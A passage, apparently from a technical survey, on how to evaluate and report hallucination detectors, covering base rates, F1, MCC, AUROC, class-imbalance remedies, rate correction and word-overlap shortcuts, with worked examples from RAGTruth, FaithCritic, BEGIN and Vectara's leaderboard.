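| Final, as faithful | 70.1% | +1.5 | 53–80% |
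| Final, left out | 74.9% | −3.3 | 48–81% |

The ranges are wide because very different critics can have the same accuracy. In the fourth row, a critic is 71.6% accurate if it accepts every faithful response and catches 63% of the hallucinated ones, or if it accepts no faithful responses and catches 94% of the hallucinated ones.

If the test used the first version, the published figure is good evidence that FaithCritic learned something that carries over to BEGIN, but if it used the final version, the figure is no evidence of that. FaithCritic's lead over the other critics is hard to interpret for the same reason. The MNLI, DNLI and DECODE critics scored between 58.8% and 61.1%, which is below the score for a constant answer in every row for the final version. Without the four counts, we can't tell whether FaithCritic beat them by judging support better or just by answering "hallucinated"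 more often on a benchmark where that is usually right.

### Question answering in RAGTruth

Several of the critics described above were trained or tested on RAGTruth, which covers three tasks: answering questions from web passages, summarising articles, and describing a business from structured data. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B each responded to every input. *Hallucination Scorer*, a report by the software company Weights & Biases on a small detector trained partly on this data, states that 44% of the 15,090 training responses and 34% of the 2,700 test responses contain hallucinations. Each task has 900 test responses.

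Chen and colleagues tested detectors on the question-answering part. They give its share of hallucinated responses as 29.1%, but that can't be the share in the responses they scored. A reader can recover the base rate of a test from its published accuracy, precision and recall. False negatives make up s(1 − recall) of all responses and false positives make up s(recall / precision − recall). Together these are all the errors, so

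s = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

The prompted Claude judge's accuracy of 80.6%, precision of 0.482 and recall of 0.856 imply an 18% base rate of hallucinated responses, and the fine-tuned Mistral detector's figures imply the same rate. This fits a count of about 160 hallucinated responses among the 900. The 29.1% presumably describes the training and test data together.

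The accuracy and F1 scores for the hallucinated class in the next table come from Chen and colleagues, except those for the constant answers. The other scores are calculated from their figures. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination.

| | Accuracy | F1, hallucinated | F1, faithful | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
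|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "faithful" | 82.2% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% | none |
| Always "hallucinated" | 17.8% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 50% | none |
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.8% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 59% | 0.16 |
| Prompted Claude | 80.6% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 87.4% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 81% | 0.59 |

Claude was less accurate than simply labelling every response as not hallucinated, which scores 82.2%, even though Claude caught about 137 of the 160 hallucinated responses and the constant label catches none. Two other versions of the judge, one with worked examples in its prompt and one with an automatically improved prompt, also scored below 82.2%. Anyone who took the base rate of hallucination to be 29.1% would wrongly conclude that Claude beat the constant label by about ten points, because the constant label would then appear to score 70.9%.

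SelfCheckGPT shows the opposite problem with F1. Its score of 0.34 makes it look more useful than it is, since flagging every response scores 0.30. It flagged about 80% of all responses, and 21% of its flags were right, compared with 18% for flags placed at random. The team chose the threshold that maximised F1, which leads to flagging nearly everything when a detector's scores carry little information, for the reason given at the start of this section.

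Mistral scores higher than Claude on accuracy, both kinds of F1, and MCC, but slightly lower on balanced accuracy. Claude catches more hallucinations (86% against 70%) but also wrongly flags more faithful responses (about 20% against 9%). Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm, so it can't be decided from a single score.

F1 is even less useful for comparing results across datasets. The table below shows the Claude judge's results on three datasets. Dolly (NC) is a small set of answers to web searches, separate from the Dolly examples used to train RAGHalu.

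| | Dolly (NC) | TRIVIA+ | RAGTruth question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share hallucinated | 44.5% | 35% | 18% |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Claude's F1 | 0.651 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Claude's balanced accuracy | 69% | 77% | 83% |

Claude's F1 is lowest on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy is highest there. On Dolly (NC), its F1 is only about 0.03 higher than it would be if it flagged every answer.

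The same comparison changes how to read a result for ReDeEP, a detector that examines a language model's internal workings. With Llama-2-7B, its F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+, and Chen and colleagues conclude that TRIVIA+ is harder. They are probably right, but it matters more that 0.535 is barely above the F1 of 0.52 from flagging every response. The comparison is inexact because ReDeEP could not process between 14% and 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses, and the base rate among the responses it did process may differ.

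### Flagging a whole task unread

Results on RAGTruth often combine its three tasks, whose base rates differ widely. The version of the test set that Yamada and Arase used has 901 hallucinated responses, of which 543 are descriptions written from structured data, 198 are summaries and 160 are answers to questions.

Suppose a program flags every response written from structured data and nothing else. It can tell which these are from the format of the source, without reading a word of the response. There are at most 900 of them, since Yamada and Arase's version leaves out some of the original 2,700 responses. The program is right about 543 and misses the other 358 hallucinated responses. Its F1 is

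2 × 543 / (900 + 901) = 0.60

or more if the data-to-text part is smaller than 900. Its accuracy is at least 68%.

Yamada and Arase's trained critics and GPT-4o all had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70 on the combined data. Their RoBERTa critic with the triplet loss had an F1 of 0.695 and an accuracy of 70%. So a program given only the task could get most of a respectable pooled score. Flagging all 2,208 responses in that test set would give an F1 of 0.58, which is not far below the critics' scores.

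A trained critic can easily learn this shortcut, because structured data is laid out differently from a news article and raising *p* whenever that layout appears lowers the training loss. The plain RoBERTa critic reportedly caught a far larger share of the hallucinated responses in the data-to-text task than in summarisation. We would expect this gap if the critic relied on the task, but it could also arise because errors in summaries are harder to find.

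AUROC doesn't solve the problem, although it is supposed to be unaffected by base rates. Suppose a test set has 900 responses for each of three tasks, and 543 of the structured data responses, 198 of the summaries and 160 of the answers are hallucinated. A detector that scores every response with its task's hallucination rate would give them about 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 respectively. Its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because all the scores are equal. Across all three tasks its AUROC is about 0.71, because a random hallucinated response is likely to come from a task with a higher score than a random faithful one.

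The remedy is to report each task separately, next to the score from giving every response the same label. In Yamada and Arase's version, where no task has more than 900 responses, flagging everything gives an F1 of at least 0.75 for data-to-text, 0.36 for summaries and 0.30 for question answering. A critic with an F1 of 0.70 on data-to-text would therefore do worse than flagging everything, while the same score on question answering would beat every detector in the table for that task.

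A baseline can also use other information that comes with a response. Some of the six language models hallucinated far more often than others, so a program given both the task and the model that wrote the response would do better than one given only the task. Guo and colleagues include two baselines of this kind in their tests. One uses only the length of the response, and the other is a simple classifier trained on word and short character-sequence frequencies, with labels from the same benchmark. Their model, which was not trained on any of those labels, beat both baselines on 25 of 31 benchmarks, but at least one baseline matched or beat it on the other six.

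### Choosing between the summary scores

HalluPeer's genuine errors are a good test of the summary scores because they are rare. The trained Qwen3-32B detector found all 20 and raised 252 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three and raised three false alarms.

| | Never flags | Trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 78.3% | 99.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 89% | 92% |
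| F1, hallucinated class | 0 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| MCC | none | 0.24 | 0.85 |

The two detectors have similar balanced accuracy. This metric gives the 20 reviews with errors the same total weight as the 1,141 without, so one missed error counts as much as 57 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for a tool that selects reviews for an expert to check. But a person who has to read every flagged review would notice a large difference, since 85% of Claude's flags are right and only 7% of Qwen's are.

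Macro F1 has a different weakness. The Qwen detector found every error, but its macro F1 is barely higher than that of a program that never flags an error. The detector's low precision reduces its F1 on the error class, while the program gets a nearly perfect F1 on the other class. Macro F1 does at least show when a critic neglects one class, and it doesn't depend on which class an author calls positive.

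MCC is also the same whichever class is positive. From the counts in the confusion table, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can be high only when the critic does well on both classes and most of its flags are right. If the critic gives every example the same label, the denominator is zero and MCC is undefined, though many programs return 0. MCC also falls as the base rate falls, even when the critic's two error rates don't change, as the second table in this section shows. It is a sensible single score for comparing critics on one test set, but a poor one for comparing scores across test sets.

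These scores all describe a critic at one threshold. AUROC measures how well it ranks responses across all thresholds, and it doesn't depend on the share of hallucinated responses, provided that the responses in each class stay alike. That makes it useful for comparing critics but a poor guide to the number of false alarms. Suppose a test set has 12 hallucinated and 1,000 faithful responses, and a critic ranks 24 faithful responses above all 12 hallucinated ones and the rest below them. Its AUROC is 976 / 1,000, or 0.976, which looks nearly perfect. But to catch all 12, it must also flag the 24, so only a third of its flags are right. Its F1 is then 0.50, the highest it can reach at any threshold.

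AUROC also needs a score for each response, but a prompted judge usually returns only a verdict. With two possible outputs, the curve has a single point between its ends, and the area under it equals balanced accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore report 0.825 as both the AUROC and the balanced accuracy of Claude on RAGTruth. They report an AUROC of 0.871 for Mistral, which does return scores. Comparing these numbers puts Claude at a disadvantage, because its AUROC reflects one threshold, while Mistral's combines many that nobody would use together. At the single threshold reported for each, Claude's balanced accuracy is higher.

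When hallucinations are rare, many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as a critic catches more of them. False alarms count heavily, and a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, instead of the 0.5 it would get on AUROC. On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT scores 0.199 and a random ranking would score about 0.18, so SelfCheckGPT is barely informative there. Its AUROC of 0.584 makes it look slightly better.

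The area under the precision-recall curve can be badly misleading for yes-or-no judges. Chen and colleagues report areas of 0.682 for Claude and 0.688 for Mistral on RAGTruth, so the two look tied. The area under two straight lines reproduces Claude's figure. The first line runs from an invented point with perfect precision and zero recall to Claude's real point (precision 0.482, recall 0.856), and the second runs from there to the point for flagging everything. The first line wrongly implies that Claude could reach a precision of about 0.74 by catching half as many hallucinations. Claude's verdicts don't show which flags to keep, and dropping half of them at random leaves precision at 0.482. If the calculation counts only the precision Claude actually achieved, the area is about 0.44.

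On TRIVIA+, the choice of calculation changes which model has the larger precision-recall area. The published areas are 0.742 for Claude and 0.632 for Mistral, but without the straight lines, Claude's falls to about 0.56. Precision-recall area is therefore not a fair way to compare a judge that returns verdicts with a detector that returns scores. The reversal doesn't mean that Mistral is the better detector on TRIVIA+, where Claude's F1 and accuracy are both higher.

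### What a report of a critic's performance should state

The four counts, given separately for each task, are the most useful results an author can publish. For the Claude judge on question answering in RAGTruth, an author could report that it caught about 137 of 160 hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged about 150 of 740 faithful ones. From these figures, a reader can calculate every score in this section except AUROC and the precision-recall area, and can estimate precision at another base rate.

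The counts are hard to interpret without the rules used to assign the labels. A report should name the dataset version and test split, and explain how it handled any third label, such as BEGIN's generic responses. If it also gives F1, it should say which class the score refers to or how it was averaged over classes. The same table should include the scores for always giving the same answer, and a task-only baseline if the results combine several tasks.

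A report should also give the threshold and identify the data used to choose it, because choosing it on the test set can inflate F1.

The number of hallucinated responses limits how precisely anyone can measure recall. If a critic catches 10 of 12, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to 95%. For Claude's 137 of 160, the margin is about five points either way, which is probably too narrow because each source has six responses and a difficult source can affect them all. Guo and colleagues account for this by resampling whole groups of items from the same source. They also exclude benchmarks with fewer than five examples of the rarer class from their overall figures.

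## When the share of hallucinations changes between training and use

Hallucinations are usually much more common in a critic's training data than in the responses it later checks. Hallucinated examples made up 41% of FaithCritic's training data, but a developer might use it to check a chatbot that hallucinates in 5% of its replies. The critic's estimated probabilities of hallucination would then be too high, and a hallucination rate calculated from its verdicts could be badly wrong.

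### How the training share affects the probability

Cross-entropy training leads a critic to estimate how likely a response is to be hallucinated among examples like those in its training set. By Bayes' rule, the score *z* of an ideal critic has two parts:

z = log(s / (1 − s)) + log(P(x | hallucinated) / P(x | faithful))

Here *x* is the source and response together, and *s* is the share of training examples that are hallucinated. The first part is the same for every response. The second is the evidence in the text, measured by how much more often *x* occurs among hallucinated examples than among faithful ones.

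The first part is zero when *s* is 50%, and only −0.36 at FaithCritic's 41%. At 5% it is −2.94, so *p* reaches 0.5 only for a text that is 19 times as common among hallucinated examples as among faithful ones. Such a critic flags very little, which gives the highest accuracy but doesn't suit a developer for whom a missed hallucination is much worse than a false alarm. When hallucinations are rare, the critic also has few examples of them to learn from, and changing the constant can't make up for that.

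### Remedies during training

Class weights increase the loss for errors on the rarer class. If *k* is the weight of a hallucinated example relative to a faithful one, the loss becomes

L = −[k y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The usual weight for hallucinated examples is *k* = (1 − *s*) / *s*, where *s* is their share of the training data. This gives both classes the same total weight. If 5% of the examples are hallucinated, *k* is 19, and an ideal critic returns 0.5 for a response that has a 5% chance of being hallucinated. Subtracting log *k* from the logit *z* before applying the sigmoid turns the output back into a probability. The main drawback is that mislabelling a faithful response as hallucinated does more damage, because that response now counts as much as 19 correctly labelled faithful ones.

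Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. In a set of 1,000 responses with 50 hallucinated ones, oversampling would include each hallucinated response 19 times, while undersampling would keep only 50 of the 950 faithful ones. If a developer keeps a share *m* of the faithful responses, the hallucinated share becomes

s / (s + m(1 − s))

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* that repeated copies can lead a classifier to overfit, which here would mean memorising the 50 hallucinated responses. Undersampling can discard useful data, in this case 900 faithful responses.

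Gao and colleagues also describe more selective methods, two of which look like a poor fit for critics. SMOTE creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. A point halfway between the vector for a wrong date in one news story and the vector for an invented name in another probably doesn't match any real pair of source and response. The other method finds pairs of examples that have opposite labels and are each other's nearest neighbours, then removes the one from the larger class. In a critic's data, such a pair could be two summaries of the same article that differ only in saying "a two-year ban" or "a five-year ban", and these pairs are among the most useful examples for training a critic.

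Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, reduces the loss on examples that a model already classifies well. If *v* is the probability the critic gives to the correct label, then

L = −(1 − v)^γ log v

Focal loss with γ = 2 keeps 1% of the ordinary loss for an example at v = 0.9 and 81% for one at v = 0.1, where v is the probability the critic gives the correct label. Developers often add a class weight as well. Under focal loss, even an ideal critic's output no longer matches the true probability of hallucination. With γ = 2 and no class weight, the loss is lowest when a response with a 5% chance of being hallucinated gets p = 0.25. Focal loss also puts the most weight on examples the critic gets badly wrong, and in a noisy dataset many of those are mislabelled.

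### Remedies after training

A developer can also leave the training alone and move the threshold. If *p* is accurate, the cheapest policy is to flag a response when

p ≥ F / (F + M)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed hallucination. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 0.1. When *p* isn't accurate, a developer can try many thresholds on held-out labelled responses and keep the best.

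Tuning the threshold requires labelled responses. At a base rate of 5%, only about 20 of 400 labelled responses are hallucinated, so the best threshold may depend on a handful of cases. Scores on the tuning data also slightly overstate performance on new data. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a claim checker that combines several commercial models. Its balanced accuracy was 80.07% on the data used to choose its rules and thresholds and 79.26% on a fresh batch.

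If a developer knows the new base rate, *u*, the log-odds can be adjusted directly by replacing the old constant with the new one:

z′ = z − log(s / (1 − s)) + log(u / (1 − u))

For a critic trained at a hallucination share of 41% and used at 5%, a raw *p* of 0.50 means z = 0, so z′ = 0 + 0.36 − 2.94 = −2.58 and the adjusted probability is about 0.07. A raw 0.90 becomes 0.40, and a raw 0.93 becomes 0.50. The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it doesn't change how the critic ranks responses, so its AUROC stays the same.

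None of the critic experiments described so far compares these remedies on the same data. In theory, class weights, resampling and a shift in log-odds all add a constant to an ideal critic's score, so any difference between them must come from how a real encoder learns from limited data. A plain critic with a tuned threshold is therefore a sensible baseline, since tuning the threshold takes little compute and is easy to undo. FaithCritic's classes are balanced enough that weighting them would probably change little.

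### When more than the label shares change

The log-odds adjustment assumes that only the label shares change, so hallucinated responses in use must resemble those in training, and faithful responses must too. The adjustment also assumes that the raw probabilities are accurate and that the developer knows *u*, which is often what the critic is supposed to measure.

A new generator usually breaks the first assumption because it makes different errors and phrases its correct answers differently. Even a new group of human writers can break it, as Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) found in *CHARP*. Their annotators rewrote 1,080 FaithDial examples so that the right reply depended on earlier turns. In one example, a seeker whose sister is a baker in France asks about working in another country. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, and the correct reply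 suggests Germany.

FaithCritic flagged 0.4% of FaithDial's own reference replies and 16.0% of CHARP's. Annotators wrote both sets to be faithful, so a higher base rate of hallucinations is unlikely to explain the fortyfold difference. One likely cause is that the critic's input leaves out the conversation, so nothing in it supports a reply suggesting that the sister move. Adding a constant to *z* would not make up for the missing conversation.

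### Measuring a hallucination rate

Researchers often run a critic on thousands of responses and report the share it flags as the model's hallucination rate. If *c* and *w* are again the shares of hallucinated and faithful responses that it flags, the expected reading is

r = sc + (1 − s)w

where *s* is now the true rate in the responses being measured. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models that each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and accepted about 89% of supported ones, on average across 11 datasets. The table shows what a critic with those rates would report.

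| True rate | Critic's reading | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 40% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 67% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 86% |

The measured hallucination rate is correct only when the true rate is 25%. It is too high when the true rate is lower and too low when it is higher, so differences between models look smaller than they are. If a developer halved a chatbot's hallucinations from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall by only about a sixth.

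If *c* and *w* are known, solving the equation for *s* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 and long used in epidemiology for imperfect diagnostic tests:

corrected rate = (r − w) / (c − w)

A reading of 13.8% gives a true rate of (0.138 − 0.11) / (0.67 − 0.11) = 0.05. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes *c* and *w* from a separate set of labelled responses, called the calibration set, and requires the critic to do better than chance. If *c* equals *w*, the formula divides by zero.

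The reading must also be at least *w*, or the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether two peer-review comments make a similar point. That classifier wrongly accepts 3.2% of dissimilar pairs, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero for any reading below 3.2%. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the reading and the classifier's error rates.

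That uncertainty can be large. Suppose a developer estimates *w* from 100 faithful responses, 11 of which the critic flagged. The 95% confidence interval for *w* runs from about 6% to 19%, so if the critic flags 13.8% of responses in use, the corrected hallucination rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 12%. Even with 1,000 faithful responses, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction when measuring how often language models recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated an error rate from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

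The formula is unreliable when a critic misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of automated customer transactions that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. When *r* is zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is, so the paper treats a near-zero reading as uninformative.

The correction also requires *c* and *w* to be the same in the calibration set and in the responses being measured. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with judges that marked language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's c − w was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one calibration set for both models can reverse their ranking. In one case, the corrected figures ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

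A more stable method, PPI++, needs labels for some responses from each model being measured:

estimated rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (critic's rate on all responses − critic's rate on the labelled sample)

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the critic is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human rate. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable when the correction with shared calibration did not. However, it cannot reuse one set of labels for every new model.

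### FaithCritic's rates against human judgements

Dziri and colleagues used FaithCritic to measure hallucination in dialogue models and asked people to judge some of the same models' responses. In the table, CTRL adds control codes that steer a model towards the source, loss truncation drops training examples with a high loss, and InfoNCE is a contrastive loss.

| Model | Trained on | FaithCritic's rate | Human rate |
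|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Original dialogues | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| T5 with CTRL | Original dialogues | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| T5 with loss truncation | Original dialogues | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| T5 | Corrected dialogues | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| T5 with CTRL | Corrected dialogues | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| T5 with loss truncation | Corrected dialogues | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| T5 with InfoNCE | Corrected dialogues | 1.4% | 19.9% |

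The critic's estimate of the hallucination rate is fairly close to the human one for models trained on the original dialogues, but far too low for models trained on the corrected dialogues. It therefore exaggerates the benefit of correcting the training data. Plain T5's hallucinations fell by 91% by the critic's measure, but by 58% by the human measure.

The human figures come from 200 responses per model, so their margins of error are about six or seven points either way, far too small to explain the gap. A lower base rate can't explain it either, as the previous section showed for the InfoNCE model. The critic's error rates must therefore differ between the two groups of models, and no single Rogan-Gladen correction would work for both.

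The human study also covered other datasets, again with 200 responses per row:

| T5 trained on | Tested on | FaithCritic's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| FaithDial | TopicalChat | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| FaithDial | CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 57.9% | 48.0% |
| FaithDial | Wizard of Wikipedia | 7.7% | 24.2% |

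The critic correctly ranks the FaithDial model as the more faithful of the two within each dataset, but it is unreliable for comparisons between datasets. Its scores suggest that the FaithDial model hallucinates nearly three times as often on TopicalChat as on CMU-DoG, while people found slightly less hallucination on TopicalChat.

The most obvious explanation for why the critic misses so much in models trained on corrected dialogues is that they share training text. FaithCritic learned to treat the workers' edited replies as faithful, and these models learned to write like those replies. If the critic relies partly on style, it will accept the models' errors too. The few edited replies that contain hallucinations could make this worse, because the critic learned to label them faithful while the generator learned to imitate them.

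The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. When asked about paramedics, a T5 model trained on the original dialogues claimed to be a nurse, a claim a critic can reject without reading the source. One trained on the corrected dialogues replied that it was a bot and then paraphrased the source. If training removed most of the invented experiences, the remaining hallucinations would mainly be small distortions of the source.

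Ghaddar and colleagues provide a partial test by running FaithCritic on responses from models trained on FaithDial and from models given only three examples in a prompt. The table uses the half of CHARP whose questions make sense without the earlier conversation. The human rate adds up three of the annotators' categories, which cover responses that add information, combine facts wrongly, or are wrong in some other serious way.

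| Model | FaithCritic's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 51.6% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 21.8% | 29% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 16.6% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | 3.9% | 5% |
| FLAN-T5-base, trained on FaithDial | 1.7% | 5% |
| GODEL-base, trained on FaithDial | 0.5% | 6% |

FLAN-T5 and GODEL, two small models trained on FaithDial, have the largest relative shortfalls, as the shared-text explanation predicts. Llama-2 was also trained on FaithDial but shows little shortfall. Ghaddar and colleagues believe Llama-2 kept some of its original chattiness, so its replies may sound less like FaithDial's. This fits the shared-text explanation, but three models are not enough to confirm it.

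They also conclude that FaithCritic exaggerates hallucination in ChatGPT and Mixtral, because those models reword the source freely. The rates in the table are too low, but they may still include false alarms, outnumbered by missed hallucinations. Annotators judged 71% of Mixtral's responses correct. If the critic wrongly flagged those as often as it flagged CHARP's reference replies, false alarms would account for about 11 points of the 16.6% hallucination rate it gave Mixtral, and it would have caught fewer than a quarter of the real hallucinations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a milder case in which a judge's 8 false positives partly cancelled its 16 false negatives, leaving the overall rate only four points off.

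FaithCritic scores were even lower in later work. Ghaddar and colleagues cite a model that scored 0.3% and a method that reduced this to 0.1%. FaithDial's own reference replies score 0.4%, although people found that 5.6% of a sample were hallucinated. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how often the models hallucinate from differences of a few tenths of a point at this level.

### Vectara's leaderboard

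The best-known public hallucination rates come from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination detection. Each language model summarises more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own critic, HHEM, scores each summary's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The rate excludes refusals, so the leaderboard also reports how often each model answers.

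Hobbs and Hinson cite the leaderboard as it stood on 22 October 2026, when rates for the latest Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7.0% and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had 5.6%. Rates on the previous test of 1,000 articles were much lower, so old and new figures aren't comparable.

With so many articles, chance shifts most of these rates by less than a point either way. The critic's own errors are a larger concern, because the published rates are the raw share of summaries that HHEM flags. If a critic is better than chance, the share it flags can't be lower than *w*, the share of faithful summaries it wrongly flags, apart from sampling error. GPT-4.1's published rate therefore means that HHEM wrongly flags at most about 5.6% of that model's faithful summaries. This limit applies only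 to GPT-4.1, and it doesn't show how many hallucinations HHEM misses.

Suppose that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both hallucinated in 5% of their summaries and that HHEM caught 70% of these. If HHEM also wrongly flagged 2.2% of GPT-4.1's faithful summaries and 9% of Gemini's, it would report hallucination rates of 5.6% and 12.1%. There is no direct evidence of such a difference, but newer models might well paraphrase more or write denser summaries. Giving all models the same articles and prompt removes one source of error from the comparison, but it doesn't remove differences in how they write.

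Researchers then at Vectara took another approach in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. It agrees with human judgements notably better than earlier automatic methods, but it works only on articles for which people have already labelled summaries.

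## Shared wording and long sources as causes of error

Critics respond to wording as well as to support, so how a model writes affects the hallucination rate a critic gives it. Critics tend to accept responses that share many words with the source. Shared words are often a sign of support, but a response can reuse the source's words and change the relations between them, for example by naming the right two people but reversing what one did to the other. Relying on wording therefore leads critics to accept hallucinated responses like this one and to reject faithful paraphrases. Long sources cause further errors, partly because of the same reliance on wording.

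### Coverage and density

*Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced two measures of copying. A program goes through the response from the first word. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also appears in the source, marks the run as copied and continues after it. Words that aren't in the source count as new. If |S| is the number of words in the response and |f| is the length of a copied run, then

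coverage = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the response's words that the source also contains. Density is the average length of the copied run each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In *Newsroom*'s example, a ten-word summary copies one run of three words and another of four. Its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words formed a single run, coverage would stay the same but density would rise to 4.9.

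The first two pairs in the next table come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which tests NLI models on sentence pairs that share words. The third pair adds a paraphrase.

| Source | Response | Label | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Faithful | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | Hallucinated | 1.0 | 1.8 |
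| The actor was paid by the judge | The performer received money from the judge | Faithful | 0.43 | 0.71 |

In each of the first two rows, the response copies "the actor", "paid" and "the judge", so its density is (4 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 1.8. Both measures give the faithful response and the hallucinated one the same score, and both score the faithful paraphrase lower than the hallucination.

### Borrowed names and faithful paraphrases

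BEGIN contains an example of superficial overlap. The source, a collection of television trivia, says that Ringo Starr, George Carlin and Alec Baldwin each narrated at least 52 episodes of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and that *Pokémon* has over 750 episodes. In a conversation about *Pokémon*, a dialogue model replied that the series appeared on TV in 1952, that Starr created it, that Carlin directed it, and that it had 100 episodes.

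A critic that only checks whether the reply's names appear in the source will find them all. To reject the reply, it has to check what each person did or detect that the source contains neither 1952 nor 100. The reply has low density because it copies little beyond the names, which shows that superficial overlap can occur without long copied passages.

The opposite error is to reject a faithful response because it uses different words. Another BEGIN source says the rapper Kendrick Lamar grew up in Compton and "embarked on his musical career as a teenager". A model's reply, which annotators judged fully attributable, says he was "raised in Compton, California and started on his musical career as a teenager". The full reply has 21 words, including copied runs of four and seven words, giving it a coverage of 0.67 and a density of 3.2. The source would support "He began making music in his teens"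 equally well, but that sentence shares only "in" and "his" with the source, so its coverage and density are both 0.29.

### BEGIN's results by density

Dziri and colleagues sorted BEGIN's responses into low, medium and high density and compared how automatic measures scored each group. Some measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words, so they naturally score copied text higher. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use trained language models to compare meaning, but they also scored copied text higher. On average, every similarity measure scored unsupported responses that copied heavily above supported responses that paraphrased.

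A measure called Q² did somewhat better. It generates questions from a response, looks for the answers in the source, and checks whether those answers agree with the response. Q² also scored copied responses higher, but it still clearly separated supported from unsupported responses when density was low.

The trained classifiers had a similar weakness. Their F1 on high-density responses was much higher for the faithful class than it was on low-density responses, but typically lower for the hallucinated class. The base rate may explain some of this, because responses that copy are probably faithful more often, and F1 for a class rises with that class's share of the data.

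### Why training rewards overlap

In most training data, word overlap between a response and its source predicts the label, because faithful responses usually reuse some of the source's words and invented claims often need words the source lacks. A critic can therefore lower its training loss by relying on overlap instead of checking for support, just as it can by relying on writing style.

McCoy and colleagues measured how well one such shortcut works in MNLI's training set. The source contains every word of the response in 2,419 examples, and it entails the response in 2,158 of them, or 89%. Since only about a third of MNLI's examples are entailed, complete overlap is roughly 16 times as common among entailed examples as among the others. For a critic with no other information, complete overlap would therefore be strong evidence that the source supports the response.

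The 261 exceptions give the critic little training signal to learn anything better. In 133 of them, the source contains a negation that the response lacks, as when the source is "I don't care" and the response is "I care". The critic can handle these with a second shortcut, rejecting a response when only the source contains "not". That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training examples, or about one in 3,000, and getting them all wrong barely raises the average loss.

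Newer datasets have the same problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a paper on an entailment dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that uses only word overlap. The rule assigns "entailment" to the highest overlap, "contradiction" to the middle range and "neutral" to the lowest. It was right 57% of the time on the unfiltered data and 40% of the time on a harder subset. Guessing among three equally common labels would be right 33% of the time.

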